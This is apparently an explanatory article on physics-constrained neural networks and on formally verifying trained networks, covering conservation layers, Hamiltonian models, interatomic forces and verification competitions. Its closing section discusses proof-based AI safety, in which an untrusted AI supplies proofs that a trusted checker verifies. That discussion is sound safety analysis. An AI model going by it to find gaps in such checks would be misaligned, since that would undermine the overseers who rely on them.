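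The estimate has to conserve energy, water and two kinds of radiation. Small violations matter because the energy they create over a long simulation could exceed the extra heating from greenhouse gases. Each law is a linear equation, so it fixes one output once the others are known. For example, if 1 kilogram of water evaporates into a column and the column's water content falls by 3 kilograms, 4 kilograms must have fallen as rain or snow. The network predicted all but four of the more than 200 outputs, and fixed layers calculated those four.

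On test data, this network violated the laws by only about 10⁻⁹ percent, and its mean squared error was within 3 percent of the best unconstrained network's. Enforcing the laws made the predicted total change in the column's heat more accurate, but not the separate parts of that total. Beucler and colleagues caution that obeying conservation laws doesn't guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate.

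The calculated outputs had larger errors than the others. Subtraction can cause this because it combines the errors of the predicted outputs. For example, if 25 predicted outputs have independent errors of about 1 each, an output calculated from their sum has an error of about 5. Beucler and colleagues reduced these larger errors by giving the calculated outputs more weight in the training loss.

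### Fields without sources

Subtraction doesn't work for laws about how outputs vary from place to place. Water hardly compresses, so as much flows into any small region as out of it, unless the region contains a tap or a drain. If f₁ and f₂ are the velocities in the x and y directions, the law is

∂f₁/∂x + ∂f₂/∂y = 0.

The left-hand side is the divergence of the flow. Hendriks, Jidling and colleagues (2020), in *Linearly Constrained Neural Networks*, have the network learn a single function g(x, y), called a potential, and calculate the velocities from its slopes:

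f₁ = ∂g/∂y, f₂ = −∂g/∂x.

The divergence is then ∂²g/∂x∂y − ∂²g/∂y∂x, which is zero because the order of differentiation makes no difference. If the network learns g = x²y, for example, the velocities are x² and −2xy, and the divergence is 2x − 2x = 0. In three dimensions, the potential has three components, and the field is its curl, a combination of their slopes that always has zero divergence.

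The method covers any linear operator constraint, meaning a law that sets a weighted sum of the outputs and their derivatives to zero. Designers need a formula that satisfies the law for every g. Physics textbooks contain many, and algebra can supply others. For the flow, suppose f₁ = a·∂g/∂x + b·∂g/∂y and f₂ = c·∂g/∂x + d·∂g/∂y. The divergence is

a·∂²g/∂x² + (b + c)·∂²g/∂x∂y + d·∂²g/∂y².

This is zero for every g only if a = d = 0 and c = −b, which gives the formula above, up to a constant factor.

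Hendriks and colleagues compared this design with a standard network on noisy measurements of a simulated divergence-free field, repeating each test 200 times. With 500 measurements, the constrained network was as accurate as the standard network with 4,000. In a separate test, the constrained network with 21 neurons did as well as the standard network with 150. Neither network used regularisation, the usual protection against fitting noise, and its absence may have favoured the constrained design.

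If a law needs second derivatives of the potential g, the network cannot use ReLU units, because their second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Rescaling the data can also change the law, for example if software stretches x and y by different amounts. Some regions allow flows that obey the law but that no single potential can produce. If water spreads out from a pipe in the middle of a pond, the flow outside the pipe has zero divergence and carries water outward across any circle around the pipe, but a flow calculated from a smooth g carries no net water across such a circle.

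### Learning an energy

A similar design can conserve the energy of a moving system. A Hamiltonian is a function H(q, p) that gives the energy of a system from its positions q and momenta p. In simple systems, momentum is mass times velocity. The slopes of H determine the motion through Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, H = ½q² + ½p². The equations give dq/dt = p, which is the velocity because the mass is 1, and dp/dt = −q, which is the spring's pull back towards the centre.

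Researchers have tried to learn Hamiltonians from data since the 1990s, according to the overview *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022). The design now called a Hamiltonian neural network comes from Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

1. The network takes q and p and returns one number, H.
2. Software calculates the slopes of H with respect to q and p.
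3. Hamilton's equations turn these slopes into the rates of change of q and p.
4. Training reduces the difference between these rates and the observed ones.

The learned H is constant during the motion, whatever the weights:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)·(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)·(dp/dt)
= (∂H/∂q)·(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)·(∂H/∂q) = 0.

Greydanus and colleagues compared this design with a plain network that predicted the rates of change directly. The test loss below measures the error in those rates, and the energy error measures how far the energy strays from its true value during a simulation. All values are in thousandths:

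| System | Test loss, plain | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, plain | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Pendulum in video images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The Hamiltonian network kept the energy closer to its true value than the plain network did in every case, though the improvement for the simulated pendulum was modest. On the real pendulum, its test loss was almost three times the plain network's. That pendulum slowly lost energy to friction, and a network with a constant H cannot represent this loss.

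### Why the energy can still drift

The proof treats time as continuous, but a computer advances the motion in steps, using a numerical integrator. The simplest one, Euler's method, keeps the rates of change fixed during each step. For the spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + h² per step, where h is the step length. With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1 percent per step and reaches 2.7 times its correct value after 100 steps, even if the network has learned H perfectly.

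Symplectic integrators prevent this build-up. One updates the momentum first, then uses the new momentum to update the position. If the mass starts at rest and h is again 0.1, the energy stays within about 5 percent of its starting value, however long the simulation runs. The energy stays bounded because the integrator exactly conserves a slightly different quantity, ½(q² + p² − h·q·p). Simulations of learned Hamiltonian systems typically use a symplectic integrator, according to *Learning Deterministic and Stochastic Forced Hamiltonian Systems* (2026).

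A better integrator can't correct an error in H. Suppose the network learns a spring stiffness of 1.1 instead of 1, and the mass starts at rest at q = 1. The learned energy stays at 0.55, but the true energy, ½q² + ½p², oscillates between 0.50 and 0.55.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) show in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* that the mismatch can accumulate in more complicated systems. Training matches only the slopes of H, and small slope errors can add up to a large error in H over a long distance. If the rates of change are wrong by less than δ and the slope of the true energy never exceeds K, the true energy drifts by less than δ·K·T in time T. With δ = 0.01 and K = 2, the drift over 10 seconds is below 0.2. The same bound applies to an ordinary network, and in their tests the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time for both kinds of network.

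### Friction, motors and unmeasured momentum

Momentum can be hard to measure. In a robot arm, for instance, it depends on the masses of the parts and the position of the joints. Lagrangian networks use position and velocity instead, as Laird and Clark (2026) explain in *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models*. Such a network learns a function L(q, v), which for a simple mechanical system is kinetic energy minus potential energy. The motion follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation,

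d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q.

For the spring, L = ½mv² − ½kq², and the equation becomes m·dv/dt = −kq. Solving the equation for the acceleration requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives of L. If the matrix has no inverse at some state, the model can't determine the acceleration there.

Most industrial systems also exchange energy with their surroundings. Stasik (2021), in *New approach for deep learning in safety-critical applications and physical systems*, gives furnaces and power grids as examples. A port-Hamiltonian network adds friction and control inputs to the equation for momentum. In the form given by *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025), it is

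dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − D·∂H/∂p + G(q)·u.

Here, u is the control input, such as a motor's force, and G(q) describes how it acts on the system. The matrix D represents friction. It must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀDv is never negative for any vector v. Designers can guarantee this by having the network learn a matrix B and setting D = BBᵀ. With v = ∂H/∂p, the velocity, the same algebra as before gives

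dH/dt = −vᵀDv + vᵀG(q)u.

Friction can therefore only remove energy, so any increase must come from the control input. If a part moves at 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.3, friction removes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 joules per second. A motor pushing it forwards with 1 newton adds 1 × 2 = 2 joules per second, so the energy rises by 0.8 joules per second.

Desai, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Learning Explicit Time-Dependent Dynamical Systems*, tested a related design on a spring with friction. Their design and a plain network both predicted the motion well, while the ordinary Hamiltonian network failed. But their design also learned an oscillating outside force that wasn't there. In a single recording, friction and a time-varying force can look the same. Penalizing the friction and force terms during training discourages such spurious forces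 but doesn't rule them out.

That design learns the outside force as a free function of time, so the force can add energy even when the system has no motor. *Pseudo-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with State-Dependent External Forces* (2022) also lets the force depend on the state, and acknowledges that this gives up the port-Hamiltonian energy guarantee. The paper adds that stricter port-Hamiltonian models typically need less data but more expert knowledge to set up.

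### Dynamics that must settle

Engineers sometimes know that a system comes to rest but don't know its energy function. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train one network to propose the rates of change of the state x and another to learn a Lyapunov function V(x). This is an energy-like function that is zero at the resting point, x = 0, and positive everywhere else. A projection layer then corrects the proposed rates whenever V would fall too slowly, so that

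dV/dt ≤ −αV,

where α is a positive number chosen in advance. V therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), and the state approaches the resting point from any starting position.

Suppose V = x₁² + x₂², α = 0.2, and the state is (1, 0), where V = 1. If the network outputs a velocity of (0.5, 1), following it would make V rise at a rate of 1. The layer changes the velocity to (−0.1, 1), so V falls at the required rate of 0.2.

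The correction uses the slope of V and fails where it is zero, so V must have no flat points except the resting point. Manek and Kolter ensure this with a network whose output is always a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of its input, to which they add a small multiple of the squared distance from the resting point. They prove that every such model is stable, even one with random weights. In their test on a pendulum with eight links and friction, an ordinary network's error kept growing during the simulation, while the stable model's error shrank towards the end because both the model and the real pendulum were coming to rest.

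This guarantee also assumes continuous time. In the example, one Euler step of half a second moves the state to (0.95, 0.5) and raises V from 1 to 1.15. The stability applies to the learned model, as Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) emphasise in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, and the real system may behave differently.

The assumption of a single resting point can also be wrong. A real pendulum can in principle balance upright, but a model of this kind can't include that second resting point because V has to decrease there. The model will therefore be inaccurate for states close to upright.

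### Which built-in assumption helps

Gruver and colleagues questioned whether Hamiltonian networks succeed because they conserve energy. These networks usually also assume that position changes at the rate given by the velocity. An ordinary network that predicts the rates of change of position and velocity separately can break this rule, for example by moving an object at 1.1 metres per second when its velocity is 1.0. Gruver and colleagues built the rule into an ordinary network, which then had to learn only the acceleration.

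On simulated pendulums and springs, this change closed most of the gap to Hamiltonian networks. The remaining gap appeared mainly in systems described by angles, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the one for acceleration and therefore easier to learn. When their simulations were equally accurate, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than ordinary ones. A penalty that pushed an ordinary network towards Hamiltonian motion didn't improve its predictions.

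The difference was larger on robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These robots touch the ground and receive commands from a controller. Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary networks on every robot tested, and networks that learned only the acceleration clearly beat both. Port-Hamiltonian terms can represent friction and control, but on pendulums with friction, the simpler network nearly matched a port-Hamiltonian model while using far fewer parameters.

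These results are strong evidence that earlier comparisons overstated the benefit of energy conservation. They aren't evidence against building in laws in general, because the link between position and velocity is itself a law. *PHDME* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a model that has Hamiltonian structure, on a wave whose starting state and energy were unlike those in training. The ordinary network's prediction collapsed to nearly constant values, while the Hamiltonian model's stayed relatively close to the true wave. But the ordinary network had no physical structure, so the comparison can't show which part of the Hamiltonian model's structure helped.

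### Forces between atoms

Conservation matters more in simulations of molecules, which can run for a million steps. Chemists train networks on the results of slow quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the potential energy of a group of atoms. The force on each atom is minus the slope of this energy with respect to the atom's position. Such a model is called conservative because its forces add no net energy when all the atoms return to where they started.

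Calculating the slopes means each prediction takes two to three times as much computation. Several leading models therefore predict the forces directly, as *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports. When forces aren't calculated from an energy, even small errors in them can repeatedly add energy to the atoms. Suppose the error at position (x, y) is (−0.01y, 0.01x). If an atom moves counterclockwise around the origin in a circle of radius 1, the error always pushes it forwards with a strength of 0.01, so the atom gains about 0.06 units of energy per lap.

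Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained a conservative and a direct version of the same network on liquid water. The direct version had about 30 percent larger force errors and was nearly conservative by their local measure, scoring 0.004 on a scale from 0 (fully conservative) to 1. But when they used it in a simulation that should have kept the energy constant, the water heated up by about 7,000 billion degrees per second. At that rate, room-temperature water reaches its boiling point in about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and chemists often simulate hundreds or thousands of picoseconds. With ORB, a general-purpose direct model that had not been trained on this data set, the water heated up about ten times faster. With the conservative version, the temperature only fluctuated around its starting value.

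Many simulations use a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. Bigi and colleagues found that this hid the problem without solving it. A thermostat acting on each atom separately could hold the right temperature, but only at a strength that slowed the movement of molecules through the water about fivefold. The simulation then had to run longer, which cancelled the time saved by predicting forces directly. A thermostat acting on all atoms together disturbed the motion less. With ORB, however, it kept the average temperature within about 1 degree of the target while the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

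To remedy this, they train one network to provide both kinds of force. The simulation uses the fast direct forces at every step and corrects them with the conservative forces every eighth step. Its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and it took only about 20 percent longer than one with direct forces alone.

Some recent results favour direct prediction for other uses. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that its separate models for force and energy beat leading alternatives on its chosen benchmarks. Used together, they were also better than a leading conservative model at finding stable arrangements of atoms. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that direct models sometimes have lower benchmark errors, perhaps because they can fit forces and energies independently. It also warns that a search for a stable arrangement may never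 converge when it uses directly predicted forces. The networks in these comparisons differ in more than whether they conserve energy, so Bigi and colleagues' matched pair is better evidence of the effect of conservation itself.

More accurate networks may reduce the drift, as Bigi and colleagues also expect, because the true forces are conservative. But teaching a network conservation through a penalty takes a lot of computation, because measuring the violation exactly can take three evaluations per atom, or 900 for 100 water molecules. For now, a direct model may be good enough for screening many materials quickly, but a long simulation at constant energy needs conservative forces.

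### Lawful models with wrong predictions

A model can obey a physical law and still have incorrect parameters. The network that learned a spring stiffness of 1.1 conserves its own energy perfectly, but its mass oscillates about 5 percent too fast. After ten oscillations, the predicted mass is nearly at the opposite end of its path from the real one.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) shows the same point with two artificial models of a pair of atoms. The first had a slightly wrong energy, and its forces were the exact slopes of that energy. The second had the correct energy but the same wrong forces as the first. The test moved one atom back and forth and compared the force with the slope of the energy. The first model got a perfect score of 1.00 and the second got 0.43, even though their forces were equally wrong.

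A model can also have small average errors in energy and force but predict other properties inaccurately. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) warns that these averages don't show how well a model predicts quantities that depend on the curvature of the energy, such as the frequencies at which a crystal vibrates. Engineers who need such a quantity have to test the model's predictions of it directly.

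One network can conserve energy much better than another without predicting motion more accurately. In Greydanus and colleagues' experiment with three bodies attracting one another, the Hamiltonian network's average energy error was about 2,600 times smaller than the plain network's. Its average test loss was higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.38, though the uncertainties were about as large as the values themselves. Neither network predicted the paths of the bodies well.

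## Proving that a trained network satisfies a constraint

No known network design guarantees that certain constraints hold, and engineers often have to assess a network that somebody else has trained. In both cases, they can try to prove that F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S without changing the weights.

### Searching for violations and ruling them out

Before attempting a proof, engineers usually try falsification, a search for a violation that follows the slope of F uphill. If a step leaves S, the search continues from the nearest point in S. Qin and colleagues ran the search from 20 random starting points to reduce the risk of missing a violation.

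Searching for violations gives an upper bound on how often a network satisfies a constraint, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose engineers examine the neighbourhoods of 100 inputs, find violations in 20 and prove that the constraint holds in 70 others. The constraint then holds in at least 70 and at most 80 neighbourhoods. Qin and colleagues judged their proof method by the gap between these bounds, since the true figure was too hard to calculate.

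Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, suggest that violations are easier to find than to rule out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It found violations in 1,182 tasks and proved that the constraint held in 1,982. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, found violations in 1,007 tasks but proved that the constraint held in only 544.

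### Bounds for a network with two units

A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), so it passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny controller with two such units, which converts a joystick position x between −1 and 1 into a motor force y in newtons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂.

The force is zero for negative x, then rises with x and levels off at 0.5 newtons. Suppose engineers want to prove that y ≤ 0.6.

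The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network:

1. Since x is between −1 and 1, x − 0.5 is between −1.5 and 0.5.
2. So h₁ is between 0 and 1, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5.
3. So y is between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

These limits are correct but too wide to prove the constraint. The upper limit combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

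Exact methods avoid such impossible combinations. They give each unit a binary variable b, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. In the encoding that Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use, four conditions force the output h to equal max(0, z):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

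The first and third conditions force h = 0 when b = 0, and the second and fourth force h = z when b = 1. All four conditions are linear, so an integer-programming solver can find the largest y over every x and every setting of the binary variables. For the joystick controller, the largest y is 0.5, which proves the constraint.

Relaxed methods let b take any value between 0 and 1, as if a unit could be half on. The two conditions containing b then reduce to

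h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, this line and the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU curve. For h₁, l is −1 and u is 1, so the triangle allows values up to (x + 1)/2. The worst case is x = 0.5, where h₁ could be 0.75 and h₂ could be 0, so the bound on y is 0.75. This is lower than the interval bound but still above 0.6.

Splitting the problem into two cases makes the proof work. When x is negative, h₁ is 0 and the force can't be positive. Otherwise h₁ equals x, and y = x − h₂ never exceeds 0.5. Engineers use the term "branch and bound" for this method of alternately splitting a problem and bounding the parts. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combine it with linear bounds calculated on graphics processors.

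*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls the exact methods complete and the relaxed ones approximate. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the constraint or finds a violation. An approximate method without splitting can fail to do either, as the triangle relaxation did here.

### Why exact proofs can take too long

Each unit that can be on or off doubles the number of possible settings. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so it could have 2³⁰⁰ settings, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method can do this quickly for every network.

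One set of competition tasks shows why. Each task encodes a 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network's inputs represent these values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A ReLU unit can check the example condition by computing max(0, C − A − B), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units detect inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no valid input makes the network's output indicate success amounts to proving that the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

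A verifier that was fast on every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly, but all known methods for 3-SAT take exponential time on the hardest problems. Trained networks are often easier to verify. If S is small, many units stay on or stay off throughout S, so they need no binary variable.

### A pendulum that must not gain energy

Earlier verifiers mostly handled linear constraints, such as a limit on one output. Qin and colleagues appear to have been the first to verify a physical law of the pendulum's kind, whose energy formula contains the square of the angular velocity ω. They relaxed the square much as the triangle relaxes ReLU. If ω lies between l and u, then

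ω² ≤ (l + u)·ω − l·u,

because the curve bends upwards and stays below the straight line between its end points. For ω between 1 and 2, the line gives 2.5 at the midpoint, where the true square is 2.25. The error is at most (u − l)²/4, so halving the range cuts the largest error to a quarter.

The general method covers any quadratic constraint. It bounds every product of two variables in a similar way and adds a positive semidefiniteness condition, which keeps the products roughly consistent with one another. A solver then finds the largest energy gain that the relaxed network and the relaxed formula allow. If that gain is negative, the real network cannot create energy anywhere in S.

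Qin and colleagues trained networks with 120 weights to predict the state of a simulated half-metre pendulum 0.1 seconds ahead. They drew a box around each test state and tried to prove the energy inequality for every state in it. A box of radius 0.02 allowed changes of about 1 centimetre in each position coordinate and 0.2 radians per second in angular velocity.

At this radius, they proved the inequality for 70.00 percent of the test points. They also searched exhaustively over a grid of 239,000 states and found no violation for 73.98 percent of the test points. The relaxation therefore missed only about 4 percentage points, and in most of the cases it failed to prove, the network did create energy. However, the grid search cannot rule out violations between grid points without a limit on how fast F can change.

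At a radius of 0.06, the gap between the two methods grew to 22.05 points. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, whose error grows rapidly as the range widens. The relaxation was about ten times faster than the grid search, and its speed advantage would grow with more state variables.

They then compared a model trained only to predict the next state with one whose training loss also penalised energy errors. At a radius of 0.06, the method proved the inequality for 34.53 percent of test points with the plain model and 64.16 percent with the penalised one. The penalised model's prediction error was a third larger, at 0.072 compared with 0.054.

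When each model fed its predictions back in for 200 steps, the penalised model followed the true motion much more closely and came to rest hanging down, while the plain model kept swinging. This shows that a model with a smaller one-step error can be less accurate over many steps. With only one trajectory from each of two models, it doesn't establish that the provable share predicts long-run accuracy in general.

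The paper attributes the comparison with the grid to the penalised model, probably by mistake. Adding 22.05 to 64.16 gives 86.21 percent, which is higher than the grid's 73.98 percent at the smaller radius, even though a larger box can only contain more violations. The plain model's 34.53 percent is consistent with the grid's figure.

Verification time depends heavily on the constraint. For two constraints on image classifiers, linear relaxations were enough, and verifying the largest network, with 860,000 weights, took 3 to 10 seconds per test point. The energy constraint needed a much slower solver, so Qin and colleagues kept that network small. Relaxations can also become looser as a constraint involves more outputs. For the sum of handwritten digits, with the same small changes to the pixels, the share of undecided cases rose from 4.2 percent with two digits to 26.1 percent with four.

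### Comparing two networks

Trees and additive models have shortcuts for finding the maximum deviation, but neural networks need the encodings above. To compare networks f and g, engineers join them into a single network that feeds the same x to both and outputs f(x) − g(x). An exact solver can then find the largest and smallest values of this difference.

Giving the trained network and the reference the same input can tighten the bound on their difference. Suppose the joystick controller has the reference g(x) = max(0, 0.5x), and the network's force and the reference force both range from 0 to 0.5. Bounding the forces separately allows a difference of up to 0.5, but analyzing the joined network shows that the maximum deviation is 0.25, at x = 0.5.

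Engineers can transfer a proof from a small network to a large one if they have a bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ. For example, if they prove that the small network never commands more than 0.50 newtons and that the large one stays within 0.05 newtons of it, the large one never commands more than 0.55 newtons. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) applies this to 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, replacing each with a network that has two layers of ten units. Checking the small networks was enough to settle one safety property in 18 cases. The other nine required checking the original networks, but the total time still fell considerably.

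Engineers can attach formulas as well as networks. One competition task compares an aircraft's taxiing controller with several linear formulas, each valid in its own region, plus a margin. In another, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and extra layers calculate how far those settings violate physical laws and equipment limits. The verifier must show that the worst violation stays within a tolerance.

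### Falling back on the collision-avoidance table

The reference function for the ACAS Xu networks is a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the table is hard to use directly because even a version thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while recent flight computers have 512 megabytes of memory. The 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

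Each ACAS Xu network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). It has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLU units and one output score for each of the five advisories. Early attempts to prove ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 tasks on the same properties.

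Those properties cover selected situations. Requiring the network to agree with the table everywhere is much stricter, and a compressed network will usually fail somewhere. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design, called a Safety Net, that uses the table wherever agreement is unproved:

1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines.
2. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that every advisory the network can give there is consistent with the table. A fast relaxed method goes first, and exact solvers take the boxes it leaves undecided.
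3. The system stores the table's entries for every box without a proof.
4. In flight, the system uses the stored entries if the current input lies in one of these boxes. Otherwise, it uses the network.

The earlier study tested one slice of the problem, containing 304,000 boxes, with fixed aircraft speeds and no time left before the loss of vertical separation. The two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases, and the stored entries took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. In this design, a failed proof uses extra memory but does not reduce safety, so a verifier that sometimes fails on good boxes is still useful.

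Christensen and colleagues built their own Safety Nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They compared each network with the original table at every grid point, rather than proving agreement over boxes. The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and small tables corrected the rest. Together, the network and its correction table were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for one system and more than 10 times smaller for the other.

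Checking grid points is simpler than proving agreement over boxes, but it doesn't cover the inputs between the points. The full tables can also be up to 10,000 times larger than the tables that were compressed. Even a network that agrees with the table everywhere will reproduce any mistakes in it.

### Training a network to be provable

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. The joystick controller's force can also come from

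y = 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − max(0, x)).

Here the inner unit lies between 0 and 1, so the outer one lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval bounds now give the force the same range as the outer unit, which proves the constraint at once. Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing its outputs, and the competition includes networks that software has rewritten for this purpose.

Verified training makes use of this freedom. An ordinary penalty measures the violation at each training example, but verified training penalises an upper bound F̄ on the violation over a whole box around the example:

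loss = prediction error + λ·max(0, F̄).

Interval bounds consist of sums, products and maxima, so a training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them. It can then adjust the weights towards a network that obeys the constraint and has tight bounds. If F̄ is zero or less for a box when training ends, that calculation proves that the network satisfies the constraint throughout the box. Other boxes need their own calculations.

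Training a network with such bounds usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5 percent of unaltered test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent of the test images a verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2 percent of unaltered images correctly, and its answers were proved to stay correct under changes of that size for 35.5 percent. For one of the networks that Qin and colleagues used in 2019, the proved share at 8/255 was 24.6 percent.

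The proved share also depends on computing time. Of 60,000 proof attempts on six such networks, 2,994 reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. For a wider version of the 2/255 network, proofs succeeded for 60.3 percent of images and ran out of time for 14.3 percent. Its true share could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 percent, so these results don't show whether widening the network made it less robust.

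### How large a network can be

The number of weights alone says little about how difficult a proof is. A huge network can be manageable if S is tiny, and a small one can be hard if S covers everything the network might receive. The 2026 competition tasks show the range:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Inputs that a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
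| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Specified ranges of encounters |
| Electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Changes in demand around a known case |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The organisers set these tasks, and the tools did not solve all of them. The transformers, from the same family as language models, had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Proofs about controllers are even harder because they have to cover repeated decisions. The running example of Akinwande and colleagues is a car controlled by a 500-unit network that acts 50 times.

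The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the 2025 contest and that the main track had 16 sets of tasks. In 2026, the results listed 13 tools and the main track had 24 sets. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second in 2026. It settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded wrong answers.

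### What a proof can miss

Most proofs treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 1. A network that performs these operations could violate a requirement that its output be at least 0.5, even though the requirement was proved. Doing the subtraction first would give 1, so the same weights can satisfy the requirement in one program and violate it in another that orders the operations differently.

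Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller and matter mainly when an output is close to its limit. The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of such cases. They used to accept a reported violation even if it broke the constraint only after a small tolerance had loosened the conditions, so one tool could prove the original constraint while another found a "violation", and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a violation can overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original conditions without any tolerance when the network is run in one fixed program, which still rounds its results.

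Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter constraint, such as F ≤ −0.001, and showing that rounding changes F by less than 0.001. Some verifiers account for rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU.

The verifier can also contain mistakes. In the main track, NeuralSAT had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid violation to support them, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. Running the network on the reported input is enough to catch a false claim of a violation, but catching a false proof is harder because another tool has to find a violation that the first one missed. Some tasks therefore contain hidden violations that the organisers know about. Eventually, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

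A correct proof can also cover too few inputs. In one set of tasks involving an indoor robot's camera, some proofs cover camera movements of only up to a hundredth of a millimetre, so they no longer apply once the robot rolls forward by a centimetre.

Even a proof with a large certification set can be about the wrong property. In one task, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. A proof shows that the estimate is close to the request, but the car can still be in the wrong place if the second network misjudges distances. In another task, the verified network is a filter that recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. The proof covers the filter's 4,000 weights but not the language model that turns each sentence into the filter's 30 input numbers. Similarly, years of proofs about single ACAS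 Xu advisories did not rule out the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found in the closed loop.

### How far proof can carry AI safety

Researchers disagree about whether formal proof could make advanced AI systems safe. The most ambitious advocates want computers, software and other infrastructure to come with proofs that no attacker in a specified class, including an AI system, can break stated safety rules. They accept that no method can verify every program, so they propose designing systems for verification from the start, much as verified training produces networks with tight bounds.

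They also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. An untrusted AI could design a controller and supply a proof that the controller meets its specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so people wouldn't need to trust the AI or understand how it found the design. Vibecheck modestly supports this view, since an AI programming tool helped two people build a leading verifier in a short time. But a verifier written by AI is itself unproved software, and its record in one competition can't replace checkable proofs.

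Critics reply that writing the specification is harder than proving that a program meets it. A programmer can state and prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never harms anything elsewhere would require a formal description of everything it might affect. For example, a series of harmless-looking messages could trigger an unknown fault in a distant database, and no list of forbidden messages would include them. The problem is worse in biology, where nobody has a complete model of how a new piece of DNA could affect the human body.

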